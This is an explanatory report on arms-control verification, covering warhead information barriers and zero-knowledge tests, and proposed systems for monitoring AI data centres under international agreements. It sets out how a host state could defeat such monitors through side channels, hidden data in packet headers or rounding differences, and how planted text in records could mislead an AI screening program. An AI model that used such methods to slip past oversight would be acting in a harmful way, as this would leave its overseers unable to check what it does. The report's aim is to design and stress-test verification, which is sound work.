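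A function that reads a chip's work would be closest to a wiretap. It would need access to the model's weights and the customers' data, and it could expose every customer whose work ran on the chip. Developers would have good reason to refuse it unless they could limit and check what it released. Limiting and checking what is released is also the main difficulty in designing monitors for data centres.

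These functions can be hard to keep separate because the manufacturer can update a chip's built-in software, and an update could turn a location reporter into something more powerful. Owners already accept this risk, because they install Nvidia's updates whether or not the chip reports its location. But a legal duty to keep the reporting function running could stop owners from removing it after an update they distrust. Vodafone Greece also acquired its interception software through an upgrade, and Ericsson had mentioned the new function in the accompanying letter.

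## Warhead inspection devices that reveal only one answer

The owner of an AI chip has to trust that the manufacturer's next update will not add a hidden function. Nuclear-armed states are unwilling to trust a rival's electronics that much near a warhead. Since the late 1980s, government laboratories and universities have tried to build a detector that reveals the answer to one agreed question about a sealed container, can do nothing else, and is simple enough for both sides to check.

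Arms control treaties have mostly avoided the need for such a detector. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia verified delivery vehicles, such as missiles and bombers, and counted warheads only indirectly (Göttsche and Kirchner, 2017). A treaty that covered stored warheads or required states to destroy warheads would need a way to tell real ones from fakes. Otherwise, a state could dismantle a convincing dummy in front of inspectors and keep the real weapon.

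Inspectors cannot look inside a warhead, because every nuclear-armed state keeps the amount and arrangement of the plutonium and uranium in its warheads secret. *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026) gives two reasons for this secrecy. These states fear that sharing such details would weaken their deterrent, and many experts argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids it, since the treaty bars these states from helping other countries build nuclear weapons. The transparency–security trade-off is extreme here, because the measurements that would best identify a warhead would also help someone copy it.

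### How an information barrier works

An information barrier is a system that measures something secret and releases only an agreed answer. For example, two states might agree to accept a container as holding a warhead component if it passes three tests. It must contain plutonium, at least 93% of that plutonium must be the isotope plutonium-239, and the plutonium must total more than 2 kilograms.

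The host places the closed container next to a detector inside a shielded enclosure. Plutonium gives off gamma rays, which pass through the container's walls, and each isotope emits them at its own energies. The detector turns each gamma ray into an electrical pulse whose height depends on the ray's energy, and a processor counts the pulses in each energy band. The processor can use these counts to determine whether plutonium is present and the proportions of its isotopes.

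Neutrons help to measure the mass. Plutonium-240 nuclei sometimes split on their own and release several neutrons at almost the same moment, so a device that counts these bursts can estimate how much plutonium-240 there is. If it finds 180 grams, and the gamma rays show that plutonium-240 makes up 6% of the total, the container holds

180 g ÷ 0.06 = 3,000 g

of plutonium. The processor compares these results with the thresholds, switches on three green lights and erases the data. The inspectors would have seen the same lights if the container had held 4 kilograms.

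Specialists call this the attribute method, because it checks agreed properties. The main alternative is the template method, in which the device compares the object's radiation with a recording from a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. Inspectors might obtain such a warhead by picking a missile at random and watching the host remove its warhead. The template method can detect smaller differences, and the measurement takes minutes instead of hours, but somebody has to store the recording, which is itself secret.

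### The Trilateral Initiative

The United States, Russia and the IAEA began working on the problem together in 1996. The two countries wanted to place plutonium from dismantled weapons under inspection without first converting it into shapes that revealed nothing, because the conversion might have taken decades. Shea (2001), who headed the IAEA office responsible for the work, describes it in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative*. The three parties considered every available measurement method and concluded that each could expose weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data. They therefore chose an information barrier with the three tests from the example above, which cover the presence of plutonium, its isotopes and its mass.

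Under their plan, a "security watchdog" would disable the system if anyone opened it. The country under inspection would build the equipment and check it for information leaks. The IAEA would have to rely on this equipment without being able to check it in its usual ways, which Shea called the agency's most challenging task. One planned safeguard was a set of plutonium samples, some that should pass each test and some that should fail, so that inspectors could see both results.

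The initiative ended in 2002, according to Laura Rockwood of Harvard's Belfer Center, but work on the device continued. VNIIEF, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, built it with American money and demonstrated it in 2009. According to Smith and Macarthur (2019) in *AVNG*, an annotated bibliography named after the device, the Russians shielded essentially a whole room, while earlier American systems used metal boxes. The Russians also relied more on software to control what information came out.

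### The UK–Norway Initiative

Britain and Norway started a joint project in 2007, the first of its kind between a state with nuclear weapons and one without. *The United Kingdom–Norway Initiative* (2010) describes an exercise they held in Norway in June 2009. The two countries swapped roles to avoid any risk of revealing British secrets. Norway played "Torland", which had promised to dismantle its ten remaining Odin bombs, and Britain played "Luvania", which sent inspectors to watch one being dismantled.

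Each country had built an information barrier from a shared design, with a germanium detector and a battery-powered electronic unit that had a green light and a red light. The barrier erased its data as soon as it had shown the result. The bomb contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium, so the barrier's program checked for cobalt. The inspectors used the barrier four times as the bomb moved through the dismantling plant, and the light was green each time.

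The hosts supplied everything the inspectors used in the secure area, including pens and numbered notepads, and read the notepads at the end of each visit. To stop the hosts from swapping the seals on doors and containers, the inspectors covered each seal with glitter glue and photographed the pattern, which nobody could reproduce. Some seals peeled off the painted walls. At times there were more inspectors than escorts, and some inspectors could have taken measurements unsupervised. Both teams were still highly confident at the end that they had met their obligations.

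Cobalt was a much easier target than plutonium. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that the partners later adapted the device to check whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 exceeded a threshold. In 2012 they tested it at Dounreay in Scotland on plutonium samples of a few hundred grams each, and then had to improve its accuracy. They also wrote one version of the software in the programming language Ada and another in assembly code, which is closer to the processor's own instructions, to find out which was easier to check. The governments call the device a research tool and say several factors would make it difficult to use in a real inspection.

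### Why both sides want to handle the device last

An inspection device needs both *certification*, which gives the host confidence that it will not leak secrets, and *authentication*, which gives the inspector confidence that its answer reflects what is in the container. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, observe that either is fairly easy to achieve alone. Achieving both is hard because each side wants to be the last to examine the device in private.

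If the host has the inspection device last, a technician could add a hidden switch that turns the light green whenever someone presses the power button twice. Glaser, a physicist at Princeton, warns in Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) that a host who owns the weapon and controls the inspection "can design a machine that always gives you a green light". But if the inspector has the device last, an engineer could add a memory chip that secretly saves the warhead's spectrum. A second private examination by either side would not solve this, because the other side would then want a third.

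The checks can also take weeks. Russia examined new American inspection equipment for New START over 30 days before approving it, according to Sandia Lab News, the newspaper of the American laboratory that made the equipment.

MacArthur and two co-authors at Los Alamos, another American weapons laboratory, propose that the two sides design the device together, each with the right to reject any part it does not fully understand. They found that a good design for certification is almost the same as a good design for authentication. Both sides want a simple, modular device that holds no secrets when switched off, with plans complete enough for an outsider to build a copy.

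Both lists include minimal functions, since every extra function is another place to hide something. A warhead detector does not need a network connection, a general-purpose operating system, or antennas like those on UNSCOM's relay stations in Iraq.

### Random selection and its arithmetic

The host could still alter a jointly designed device after both sides have approved the plans. The Los Alamos proposal therefore calls for several identical copies. The host checks all of them in private, and the inspector then chooses at random which copy to use and which to take home and dismantle. The host cannot know in advance which copy the inspector will pick, so an altered copy might be dismantled and discovered. The inspector cannot hide a recorder in the copy that measures the warhead, because the host has the last private look at it and the dismantled copies never come back.

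Suppose the host presents 10 devices, has secretly altered 2, and the inspector dismantles 3. There are C(10,3) = 120 possible choices of three devices, and C(8,3) = 56 of them contain only honest ones. The chance of finding at least one altered device is

1 − C(8,3)/C(10,3) = 1 − 56/120 ≈ 53%.

If the inspector dismantles 5, it rises to

1 − C(8,5)/C(10,5) = 1 − 56/252 ≈ 78%.

Cheating is less attractive than the 53% suggests, because the host also needs the inspector to choose an altered device for the measurement. The table shows both chances if the inspector uses one of the ten devices and dismantles three or five of the others. Cheating succeeds if the inspector uses an altered device and all the dismantled ones are unaltered.

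| Devices altered | Caught, 3 dismantled | Cheating succeeds, 3 dismantled | Caught, 5 dismantled | Cheating succeeds, 5 dismantled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 53.3% | 13.3% | 77.8% | 8.9% |
| 3 | 70.8% | 12.5% | 91.7% | 5% |

With three devices dismantled, a cheating host succeeds at most about one time in eight, and to reach that rate it must accept at least an even chance of being exposed. Dismantling five improves the inspector's odds but uses up half the devices.

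MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues warn in *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool* against treating the method as a cure-all. The numbers above assume that nothing changes after the selection. If the measurement device spends the night in the host's building, the host could swap it, and the unaltered copies in the inspector's laboratory would not reveal the swap. The inspector therefore has to guard or seal the device. Moving the dismantling to the inspector's own laboratory does give engineers the time and tools to do it completely.

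The same paper recommends building the system from modules, which are cheaper to duplicate and easier to ship. Its example is a neutron detector made of six plastic slabs, one or two of which the inspector could take home. Very small modules are a bad idea because people lose track of them.

The arithmetic also holds only if the inspector recognises an alteration. A hidden switch made of wire and solder is easy to spot, but a few extra transistors among the billions in a modern processor are not.

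### Why an old chip is easier to trust

In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (2019), Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser describe a template device built around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. They chose a processor that people can examine completely, the MOS 6502 from the 1970s. It has 4,237 transistors, and enthusiasts have photographed the chip, worked out its full circuit and built a working copy from separate transistors. By contrast, one of the American devices intended for inspecting warheads ran on Windows XP.

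Kütt and Glaser give two reasons to trust the old chip. It is thousands or even millions of times less capable than a modern one, which leaves little room for a hidden program. It is also implausible that someone in the 1970s built in a flaw to defeat a warhead inspection device that did not yet exist, and that nobody has noticed it since.

The computer only has to do simple sums. It records 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two to three minutes, and sorts them into 12 broad energy bands. It then compares the count *M* in each band with the template's count *T*, using a standard statistical measure:

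χ² = Σ (*M* − *T*)² / *T*.

If every band of the template held 10,000 counts, chance would typically shift each one by about 100. A shift of that size adds 100² ÷ 10,000 = 1 per band, or about 12 in total. If someone had replaced part of the warhead and shifted each band by 300, each would add 9, for a total of about 108. Kütt and Glaser set the limit at 100 for their demonstration, so this object would fail. The parties to a real treaty would have to negotiate the limit. Kütt and Glaser made 150 measurements of a cobalt source and 150 of the same source with a little caesium added, and the two sets of results did not overlap.

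Their program is about 4,000 bytes, roughly two pages of text, so an inspector could read all of it. The two radioactive sources were much simpler than a warhead, but the experiment showed that such an old computer is fast enough.

A host could still put a modern chip inside an old case. Kütt and Glaser suggest using X-ray microscopes to compare each processor with the known circuit, and storing the program on punched cards, which people can inspect by eye. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) objects that someone would still have to check the software, and proposes an information barrier with no programmable processor. The barrier's analog circuits examine selected parts of a neutron measurement, and the paper reports that they could tell highly enriched uranium from a fake made of depleted uranium. However, engineers would have to change the circuit's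 components to make a different measurement, whereas a computer would need only a new program.

### Comparing warheads without recording a secret

An information barrier records a secret and then has to keep it from leaking. Glaser, the computer scientist Boaz Barak and the physicist Robert Goldston looked for a way to avoid recording it. Their paper *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) adapts the zero-knowledge proof, a method from cryptography for convincing someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

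In this method, a beam of neutrons passes through the warhead and strikes a row of detectors behind it. Dense parts block more neutrons, much as bones block more X-rays, so the detectors would normally record a picture of the design. To prevent this, the host privately exposes the detectors to neutrons before the inspection, so that together they already hold the negative of the picture expected from a genuine warhead. The detectors are tubes of tiny droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons strike them, and they contain no electronics that either side could tamper with.

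Suppose the agreed total is 1,000 bubbles per detector. Enough neutrons pass through one part of a genuine warhead to make about 400 bubbles in the detector behind it, so the host preloads that detector with about 600. A thinner part lets through enough neutrons to make 700, so the host preloads the detector behind it with 300. If the inspected warhead is genuine, every detector ends up with about 1,000 bubbles, as if nothing had been in the beam, and the inspector sees a uniform image that anyone could have predicted. If the host has replaced the first part with a lighter material that lets through enough neutrons to make 550 bubbles, the detector behind it shows 1,150.

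The random variation in the counts must not reveal the warhead's secret number either. A count of 1,000 typically varies by about √1,000 ≈ 32. If the host preloaded exactly 600 bubbles every time, only the 400 from the warhead would vary, by about √400 = 20. An inspector who saw enough repetitions could calculate the secret number from this smaller variation. Preloading with a neutron beam prevents this because the preloaded count also varies, so the total varies by about 32 in every detector.

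A dishonest host could preload the detectors with the negative of a fake warhead. The inspector therefore asks for two sets of preloaded detectors, which should be interchangeable, and randomly places one behind the inspected object and the other behind a reference warhead known to be genuine. If the host has prepared one set for the fake, that set has a 50% chance of ending up behind the reference warhead, in which case neither picture is flat and the cheating is exposed. The host's chance of escaping detection five times in a row is (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspector's confidence after five rounds at 95%.

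A picture that is not flat contains information about the objects, so a host who cheats risks exposing its own secrets. This risk discourages cheating, but an honest host could also expose information by preloading a detector incorrectly.

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tested the idea with blocks of aluminium and steel hidden under a metal hood. They used seven bubble detectors and compared one matching arrangement and four altered ones with the reference. The method confirmed the matching object without revealing its layout, and it could pick out objects that differed significantly. They also worked out the odds for a larger inspection. If a host presents nine fakes alongside one genuine reference, and a mismatched test wrongly passes 10% of the time, the host escapes detection in one round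 with a probability of at most

1/10 + 0.1 × 9/10 = 19%.

Philippe and colleagues used no nuclear material and viewed the objects from only one direction with neutrons of one energy. In a real inspection, the host would also have to make sure that inspectors only counted bubbles, because the neutrons make the detectors slightly radioactive, and measuring that radioactivity could reveal how the host had preloaded them.

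### What a green light leaves out

A device that answers one question cannot detect violations outside that question. In the earlier example, the limit was 2 kilograms of plutonium. A host with ten warheads of 4 kilograms each could remove 1.9 kilograms from every one, keeping 19 kilograms in total, and all ten would still pass. A template or a zero-knowledge comparison would probably catch this. But neither would detect an undeclared warhead in the next building, just as a data-centre monitor that checked one limit could miss a different kind of violation. UNSCOM exposed Iraq's biological weapons programme partly because its inspectors could follow up an odd import of bacterial food, which no pass-or-fail device would have flagged.

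The British and Norwegian teams also had what they call the initialisation problem. Their green light meant that a container held the declared material, but not that the material had come from an Odin bomb. Serial numbers and redacted documents made the inspectors more confident of its origin but did not prove it. Comparing objects with a reference warhead does not solve the problem, because if the reference is a fake, identical fakes will pass. Taking the reference from a deployed missile makes a fake less likely, since a state would not want to rely on fake warheads for its defence.

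Thresholds can give away secrets. To agree on a minimum of 2 kilograms, the host has to admit that its warheads contain at least that much, which is why the Norwegian and British device could not test for mass until a host was willing to give some indication of it. Repeated tests with different thresholds would reveal far more. If an inspector knew only that the amount was below 8 kilograms, and could choose a new threshold after each answer, ten answers would narrow it down to within

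8,000 g ÷ 2¹⁰ ≈ 8 g.

The two sides therefore need to fix the thresholds in advance and prevent either one from changing them later.

Mistakes are also difficult to investigate. If a device wrongly rejected 1% of genuine warheads, an inspection of 500 would produce about five false alarms. Since the device erases its data, the inspector could not check the spectrum to learn whether the host had cheated or the detector had drifted. Repeating the test would correct a random error but not one caused by a faulty detector.

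In 2019 Kütt and Glaser concluded that thirty years of research had not produced a device that a host would allow near a real warhead and an inspector would fully trust. Distrust of the equipment had kept such measurements out of arms control. No treaty since then is publicly known to have relied on an information barrier or a zero-knowledge test to confirm warheads, and the analog design of 2026 is still experimental. Politics also played a part. The Trilateral Initiative ended seven years before the Russian laboratory demonstrated that its device worked, because relations between Washington and Moscow had changed.

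## Designs for monitoring AI data centres without copying their secrets

Unlike a warhead, which stays the same while a detector establishes one fact about it, an AI data centre performs millions of computations a day, and the same chips can switch from permitted to forbidden work within hours. Suppose two rival states agree to run only registered AI models and never to use them for purposes such as automated fraud. Each state needs evidence that the other's data centres follow these rules. The evidence must not expose model weights or customers' data, and the monitoring equipment must not give hackers a new way in.

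*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper by Cankaya, proposes a way to monitor AI data centres without copying their secrets. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that favours international limits on AI. Cankaya assumes the hardest case, in which the host and the inspector are hostile governments with the world's best hackers. The equipment has to fit existing data centres and should cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%. Cankaya calls the design a draft and asks readers to find its mistakes.

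### One record's path through the system

Suppose a customer asks a chatbot to summarise a contract. The request reaches a group of AI servers through an optical fibre, the servers' only link to the outside. On the way, it passes a network tap, a device that reads the traffic on a link. The model's answer passes the same tap on its way out.

The tap cannot distinguish the contract from any other data. It groups the passing packets (the small blocks in which networks send data) and computes a hash of each group. It signs these hashes and sends them to the inspector, who receives nothing else. The hashes commit the host to this version of the traffic.

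The host also needs to know that the tap sends only hashes. A splitter made of fused glass fibres divides the light on the tap's outgoing line, so the host receives the same signal as the inspector. The host can then recompute the hashes from its own copy of the traffic and compare them with those the tap sent. The tap does not send timestamps, because the last digits of a precise timestamp could carry hidden data. Instead, the host and the inspector each record when a hash arrives.

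The host stores the traffic with a list of claims about it. One claim might be that a certain sequence of hashes covers a customer's request and model B's answer.

Three weeks later the inspector chooses some hashes at random, and one of them belongs to the contract. The inspector's choice travels over a one-way link into an audit room inside the host's data centre. The room is air-gapped apart from a few such links, which both sides watch. It contains at least three computer systems from different suppliers. The host trusts one, the inspector another, and a third party the last.

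The host now has to feed the matching traffic into the room. Each system hashes the traffic to check that it is the original, reassembles the request and answer, and reruns model B on the request. If model B produces the same answer, the host's claim about the record holds up. Software then checks that model B is on the register and that the answer did not serve a forbidden purpose.

The systems compare their verdicts and release a result only if they agree. That result can be just the record's hash if the record passes, or a pointer to the hash of the suspicious data if it breaks a rule, so nobody on the inspector's side reads the contract.

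If the host cannot produce the traffic, or the traffic does not match its hash, the host fails the check. A re-run that gives a different answer is harder to interpret, since the cause may be a lie or a technical fault. If the three systems disagree, nothing leaves the room and an investigation begins.

### Why the design keeps these jobs apart

The tap has to read every customer's data at full speed, all day, so a flaw could expose all of it. Cankaya therefore wants the tap's functions fixed in its circuits, with no software for an intruder to rewrite. That would stop intruders from switching on a dormant copying function, as they did in the Greek telephone exchanges. But someone could still copy the traffic by replacing the tap with another device, so the design also needs guards, cameras and inspections.

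Evaluation needs complicated software that people can update, because rules change and someone has to judge what an answer was for. This software will probably have flaws, but in the audit room it handles only a small sample of records, in isolation, with no customers waiting. The inspector can also recheck old records with better software, so a cheating host has to evade detection by future software as well as current software.

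Within the audit room, Cankaya separates fast hardware from the *trusted computing base*, the parts that must work correctly for the system to be secure. Like the processor in a warhead detector, this base should be small enough for engineers to check completely, but only AI chips can re-run a large model quickly. So a small device, the instructor, sends the model and the request to untrusted AI chips, called the executor. The executor returns its own answer, and the instructor compares it with the answer the host claims to have produced. The instructor withholds the claimed answer from the executor because a malicious program there could simply send it back.

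Comparing two strings of bits is simple enough that engineers can prove a circuit does it correctly. Cankaya cites TrustGuard, an earlier prototype in which a small device checks an untrusted processor's results before they leave the computer. The device's hardware code was only 3,543 lines long.

Neither side has to trust the other's chips, so the design avoids the dispute over who examines a warhead detector last. This matters because researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by altering only the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Both sides need to trust only simple parts, such as glass splitters, which they can examine under an ordinary microscope or take to a laboratory.

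Each side still has to check what the other's equipment sends. The inspector's device might hide a message in the timing or wavelength of its light, so the host runs a gateway that converts the outgoing signal to electricity and then generates a new light signal from it. The inspector might suspect the gateway of altering the results, so another splitter returns a copy of the gateway's output to the inspector's device for comparison.

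A dishonest host could also hide messages in packet headers, because computers can fill some header fields, such as port numbers, with almost any value. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway that overwrites these fields with random numbers. The numbers come from a coin-flip protocol, so neither side can choose them. In a typical protocol of this kind, each side commits to a secret random number before seeing the other's, and then both reveal their numbers and combine them.

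When the audit room re-runs a model, it must get exactly the same answer, because a host could hide data in any differences it ignored. This is difficult because AI chips round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a chip rounds to whole numbers. If it adds 0.4 to 1,000 and then adds another 0.4, it rounds down each time and the total stays at 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, which rounds to 1, and the total is 1,001. Real chips round much more finely, but the order of billions of additions can still change a word in an answer.

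Cankaya proposes that the host record whatever determines the order, including the chip type, the software version and the number of requests the chip handled together. Using this method, Cankaya has exactly reproduced a small language model's results, though the software is still inefficient.

### The Oxford proposal for a neutral data centre

Harack, Trager and colleagues at Oxford and elsewhere had proposed a similar system in 2025, in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They conclude that states could probably verify rules about AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They describe two ways to produce the hashes. One uses security functions already in some AI chips, including remote attestation, a processor's signed statement about the software it is running. The other uses narrow-purpose hardware in the network.

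Harack and colleagues see major difficulties in adding new monitoring functions to AI chips. Manufacturers guard their designs, nobody can check a finished chip completely without destroying it, and new chips would take years to replace old ones. Network monitors do not need the most advanced chips, so rival states could build them together in an older factory or test them afterwards, and might have them ready in several months.

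The two designs differ most in where the audit takes place. Harack and colleagues want states to build, check and guard a neutral data centre together, and hosts would send their records there. Under Cankaya's plan, confidential data never leaves the host's building, even in encrypted form. Suppose every audit site has a 2% chance each year of a successful theft. A single neutral centre then has about a 10% chance of at least one theft in five years, and ten separate rooms have a combined chance of

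1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%.

But a thief in the neutral centre could steal from all ten hosts at once, so the average number of victims is the same. The neutral centre is better if the states can protect one site much more thoroughly than ten. They would have to agree on equipment they all trust, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls "a tall order". Harack and colleagues ask whether several independently built devices could replace a shared one in the network, and Cankaya's design develops this idea.

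The Oxford report also considers armed forces, which may not want rivals to know where their AI hardware is. Inspectors could check a small data centre inside a shipping container, and the host could then hide the container anywhere while sensors reported any tampering. But a hostile inspector could set off a small earthquake and note exactly when the sensors in each container reacted. After a few shocks from different places, the inspector could calculate where the containers were. Against this, Harack and colleagues suggest shielding and less precise sensors, and they call the whole idea highly speculative.

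### How many records to check

Perfect security against a hostile state is probably impossible. Cankaya instead assumes a *covert adversary*, a term from cryptography for an opponent who will cheat only if it expects to stay hidden. If *p* is the chance of getting caught, *L* the cost of getting caught and *G* the gain from cheating, this opponent is deterred when

*p* × *L* > *G*.

If a state would gain 100 units by cheating and lose 1,000 if discovered, any chance of detection above 10% is enough to deter it. If it would lose only 150, the chance must be above 67%. If it would lose 80, even certain detection does not deter it. Monitoring equipment affects only the chance of detection, *p*. The loss, *L*, depends on how other governments react, and the gain, *G*, may be enormous if a state believes that a secret lead in AI would be permanent.

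Random checks can make *p* high at low cost. If 1% of records are false and the inspector checks 300 at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

The chance of finding at least one false record depends on the share of records that are false and the number of checks. It hardly depends on the total number of records, so 300 checks work about as well for a billion records as for a million.

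| Records checked | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Nearly 100% | 95% |

These figures apply only if the software in the audit room identifies every false record it checks. If it missed half of them, 300 checks would detect a 1% rate of cheating about 78% of the time.

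Sampling is also weak against rare violations. Suppose a data centre handles a billion requests a day, 100 of which the host uses to plan a cyberattack. An inspector who checks 300 records every day for a year has only about a 1% chance of finding any of them. Sampling can expose a large secret programme, but it is unlikely to catch a few especially valuable uses.

False alarms are another problem. If one honest record in 10,000 failed through a technical fault, 3,000 checks a day would produce about 110 false alarms a year. An inspector who treated each one as cheating would soon wreck the agreement, but a host that could blame every failure on a fault would be less afraid to cheat. Cankaya wants the two sides to measure typical faults before the system is used and agree in advance how to investigate failures.

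Zero-knowledge proofs might one day replace the audit room by letting the host prove that it ran a model correctly without showing the inspector's equipment any data. An existing system, zkLLM, takes about 13 minutes on one AI chip to prove a single run of a fairly small model. In Cankaya's example, a host with 200,000 chips uses 100 of them to produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all the proofs succeed, the inspector can be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the day's requests broke the rules. These proofs do not yet reproduce the chips' rounding, which Cankaya considers an intricate, unsolved problem.

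### Leaks that bypass the taps

A host could do forbidden work on its servers and send out the results through a side channel, such as radio waves or sound. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), also by Cankaya, surveys these channels. Researchers have made ordinary memory chips emit radio signals that carried 100,000 bits a second through a concrete wall. Others have used ultrasound to send 17 million bits a second through six centimetres of steel. Power cables and cooling water can also carry signals.

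The Shannon–Hartley theorem limits how much data such a channel can carry:

*C* = *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*),

where *C* is the number of bits per second, *B* the range of frequencies in hertz, *S* the strength of the signal and *N* the strength of the noise. To hold a radio channel one gigahertz wide to 1,000 bits a second, the inspector has to make the noise about 1.4 million times stronger than the signal.

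Metal enclosures would weaken the signal, and jammers would add noise. The inspector controls the jammers, so its sensors can subtract the known noise and still detect a hidden transmitter. Other measures in the study are mechanical. Cooling water could fall through air into a tank to interrupt sound travelling along the pipes. A glass plate under each rack would shatter if somebody drilled up from a tunnel.

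The study estimates that the parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for a group of eight racks, or about 0.1% to 0.5% of the racks' price. This excludes guards and inspections, and taking apart ten racks to look for hidden devices could destroy hardware worth tens of millions of dollars. The estimate comes from three weeks of research and depends heavily on the price of power filters. Filters on sale today let slow signals through, and the 64 power cables of one group could together leak 640,000 bits a second or more, so the inspector would also have to add noise to the cables.

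The study accepts a leak of a few thousand bits a second, because stopping every last bit would cost far more. At 5 kilobits a second, a channel carries 625 bytes a second, or

625 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 20 gigabytes a year.

A model with a terabyte of weights would take about 51 years to leak. Even a model of 70 gigabytes would take more than three years, and would probably be out of date by then. According to the study, this rate would also be too low for the usual way of splitting a training run between sites, which requires constant exchanges of data.

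Much smaller amounts of data would still get out. A 256-bit encryption key would take a twentieth of a second to send, and a 100-megabyte add-on that changes how a model behaves would take less than two days. At six bytes a word, the channel could carry about 100 words a second, or nine million a day, enough for hacking instructions or the plans for a weapon. A host could therefore secretly use a permitted model for a forbidden purpose, which Cankaya considers the hardest violation to detect.

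The limit also has to apply to the data centre as a whole. If 100 groups of servers each leaked 5 kilobits a second, they would together leak a terabyte in about six months.

Regular memory wipes would make it harder for a host to do hidden work. The inspector fills a group's memory with random data, then asks the host for randomly chosen pieces of it, allowing too little time to fetch them from elsewhere. A host that kept a secret model in memory would not have room for all the random data. Cankaya estimates that wiping a group's main memory would take tens of minutes, and wiping its built-in disks would take hours.

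### Ways the design could fail

Taps can monitor only the sites where inspectors install them. Cankaya and colleagues do not cover undeclared data centres in their proposal. Harack and colleagues would look for them using satellite images, intelligence and information about electricity supplies. Chip location checks could also help. But Harack and colleagues make the cautious assumption that developers will learn to spread a training run across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. Small sites use less power and are easier to hide, so a treaty could fail even if every tap worked.

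At declared sites, a tap at the edge of a data centre captures requests and answers but not the traffic between servers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that taps further from the chips may be less useful for this reason. Taps between the chips would capture more but would have to handle far more data. With taps only at the edge, a host could train a forbidden model unnoticed. The inspector would then have to catch the model as it was sent out over the network, and someone might carry it out on a memory stick instead. AI agents that use the internet also complicate inspection, because they exchange data with outside computers that the inspector does not monitor.

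A host would struggle to attack the inspector's equipment undetected, because it has to replace the real hashes with false ones that will still match plausible records months later. If it only switches off a tap, the inspector will notice that the hashes have stopped. But the host can practise in secret on copies of the equipment and wait to attack until its method works reliably. It could also plant text in its records to mislead an AI program that screens them. Cankaya does not settle how a device should raise an alarm that neither government could block or misuse.

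A dishonest inspector could also rig the inspection equipment to leak secrets through deliberate faults. Whether the equipment releases a result or reports a fault can carry one bit of secret information. With 100 unexplained faults a year, the inspector could obtain a 256-bit key in less than three years. The two sides therefore need to agree on a maximum number of faults.

The covert-adversary assumption gives less protection against theft than against cheating. A host that runs a secret programme has to stay hidden for months, and the inspector needs to catch it only once. Theft may take just one successful attempt. If a state steals a model's weights and the host discovers this a week later, the state suffers political damage but still has the weights. The assumption gives no protection against criminals or a state outside the agreement, who may not care about being discovered afterwards.

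The risk of theft is highest in the audit room, because programmable equipment that the inspector trusts processes model weights and customers' data there. Cankaya warns that even a few leaked bits could matter, so the room needs much stricter protection than the rest of the data centre. It could be as small as three racks, which would make it easier to protect. But the room and the inspector's equipment are there only for monitoring, so the host has to accept some new risk.

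An inspector might also learn secrets from the information it is supposed to receive. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*, an article on the military affairs website *War on the Rocks*, that a series of harmless-looking reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. If a tap sent one hash for every megabyte of traffic, for example, the inspector could count the hashes to see how busy the data centre was. Dummy traffic could disguise this, though it would use some network capacity. Daley calls it "conjecture" that monitors could truly separate evidence of compliance from secrets when the opponent is a state.

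He also describes how the transparency–security trade-off could get worse over time. A host that fears spying gives the inspector less data. This leaves more doubt about cheating, so the inspector's government demands more access. Late checks are another weakness, because an inspector who finds a forbidden model after the host has trained and copied it cannot prevent its use. Cankaya's system could check records sooner, but the audit would then have to keep up with the data centre.

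### What engineers have built

By mid-2026, engineers had built versions of several parts of these designs, mostly for other purposes. The Frankfurt stock exchange uses 60 devices to tap and record its network traffic, and about 100 American telecommunications companies use taps for lawful interception.

| Part | What existed by mid-2026 | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Network tap | Commercial taps that copy traffic | A tap that sends only hashes, which both sides can check |
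| Gateway that rewrites headers | A prototype on a reprogrammed network switch | A version with its functions fixed in its circuits |
| Exact re-running | A demonstration with one small model | Efficient software for the largest models |
| Audit room | Related prototypes, such as TrustGuard | A complete room with equipment from rival parties |
| AI program that screens records | A demonstration that distinguished training from ordinary use | Evidence that it can withstand deliberate deception |
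| Side-channel defences | Commercial enclosures and filters | A cheap combined system that attackers have tested |

The screening program in the table worked from readings such as power use and temperature. It did not have to judge what a customer wanted from a model, which is much harder.

When Cankaya wrote *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, no public demonstration had combined these parts into a working system. Amodo Design, an engineering company, was studying taps for AI data centres and had run early experiments with memory wiping. Cankaya reports that about 40 people met in Berkeley, California, to plan the next steps, and that participants became more interested in building small demonstrations from ordinary parts. They also worried that monitoring equipment would add to a data centre's attack surface.

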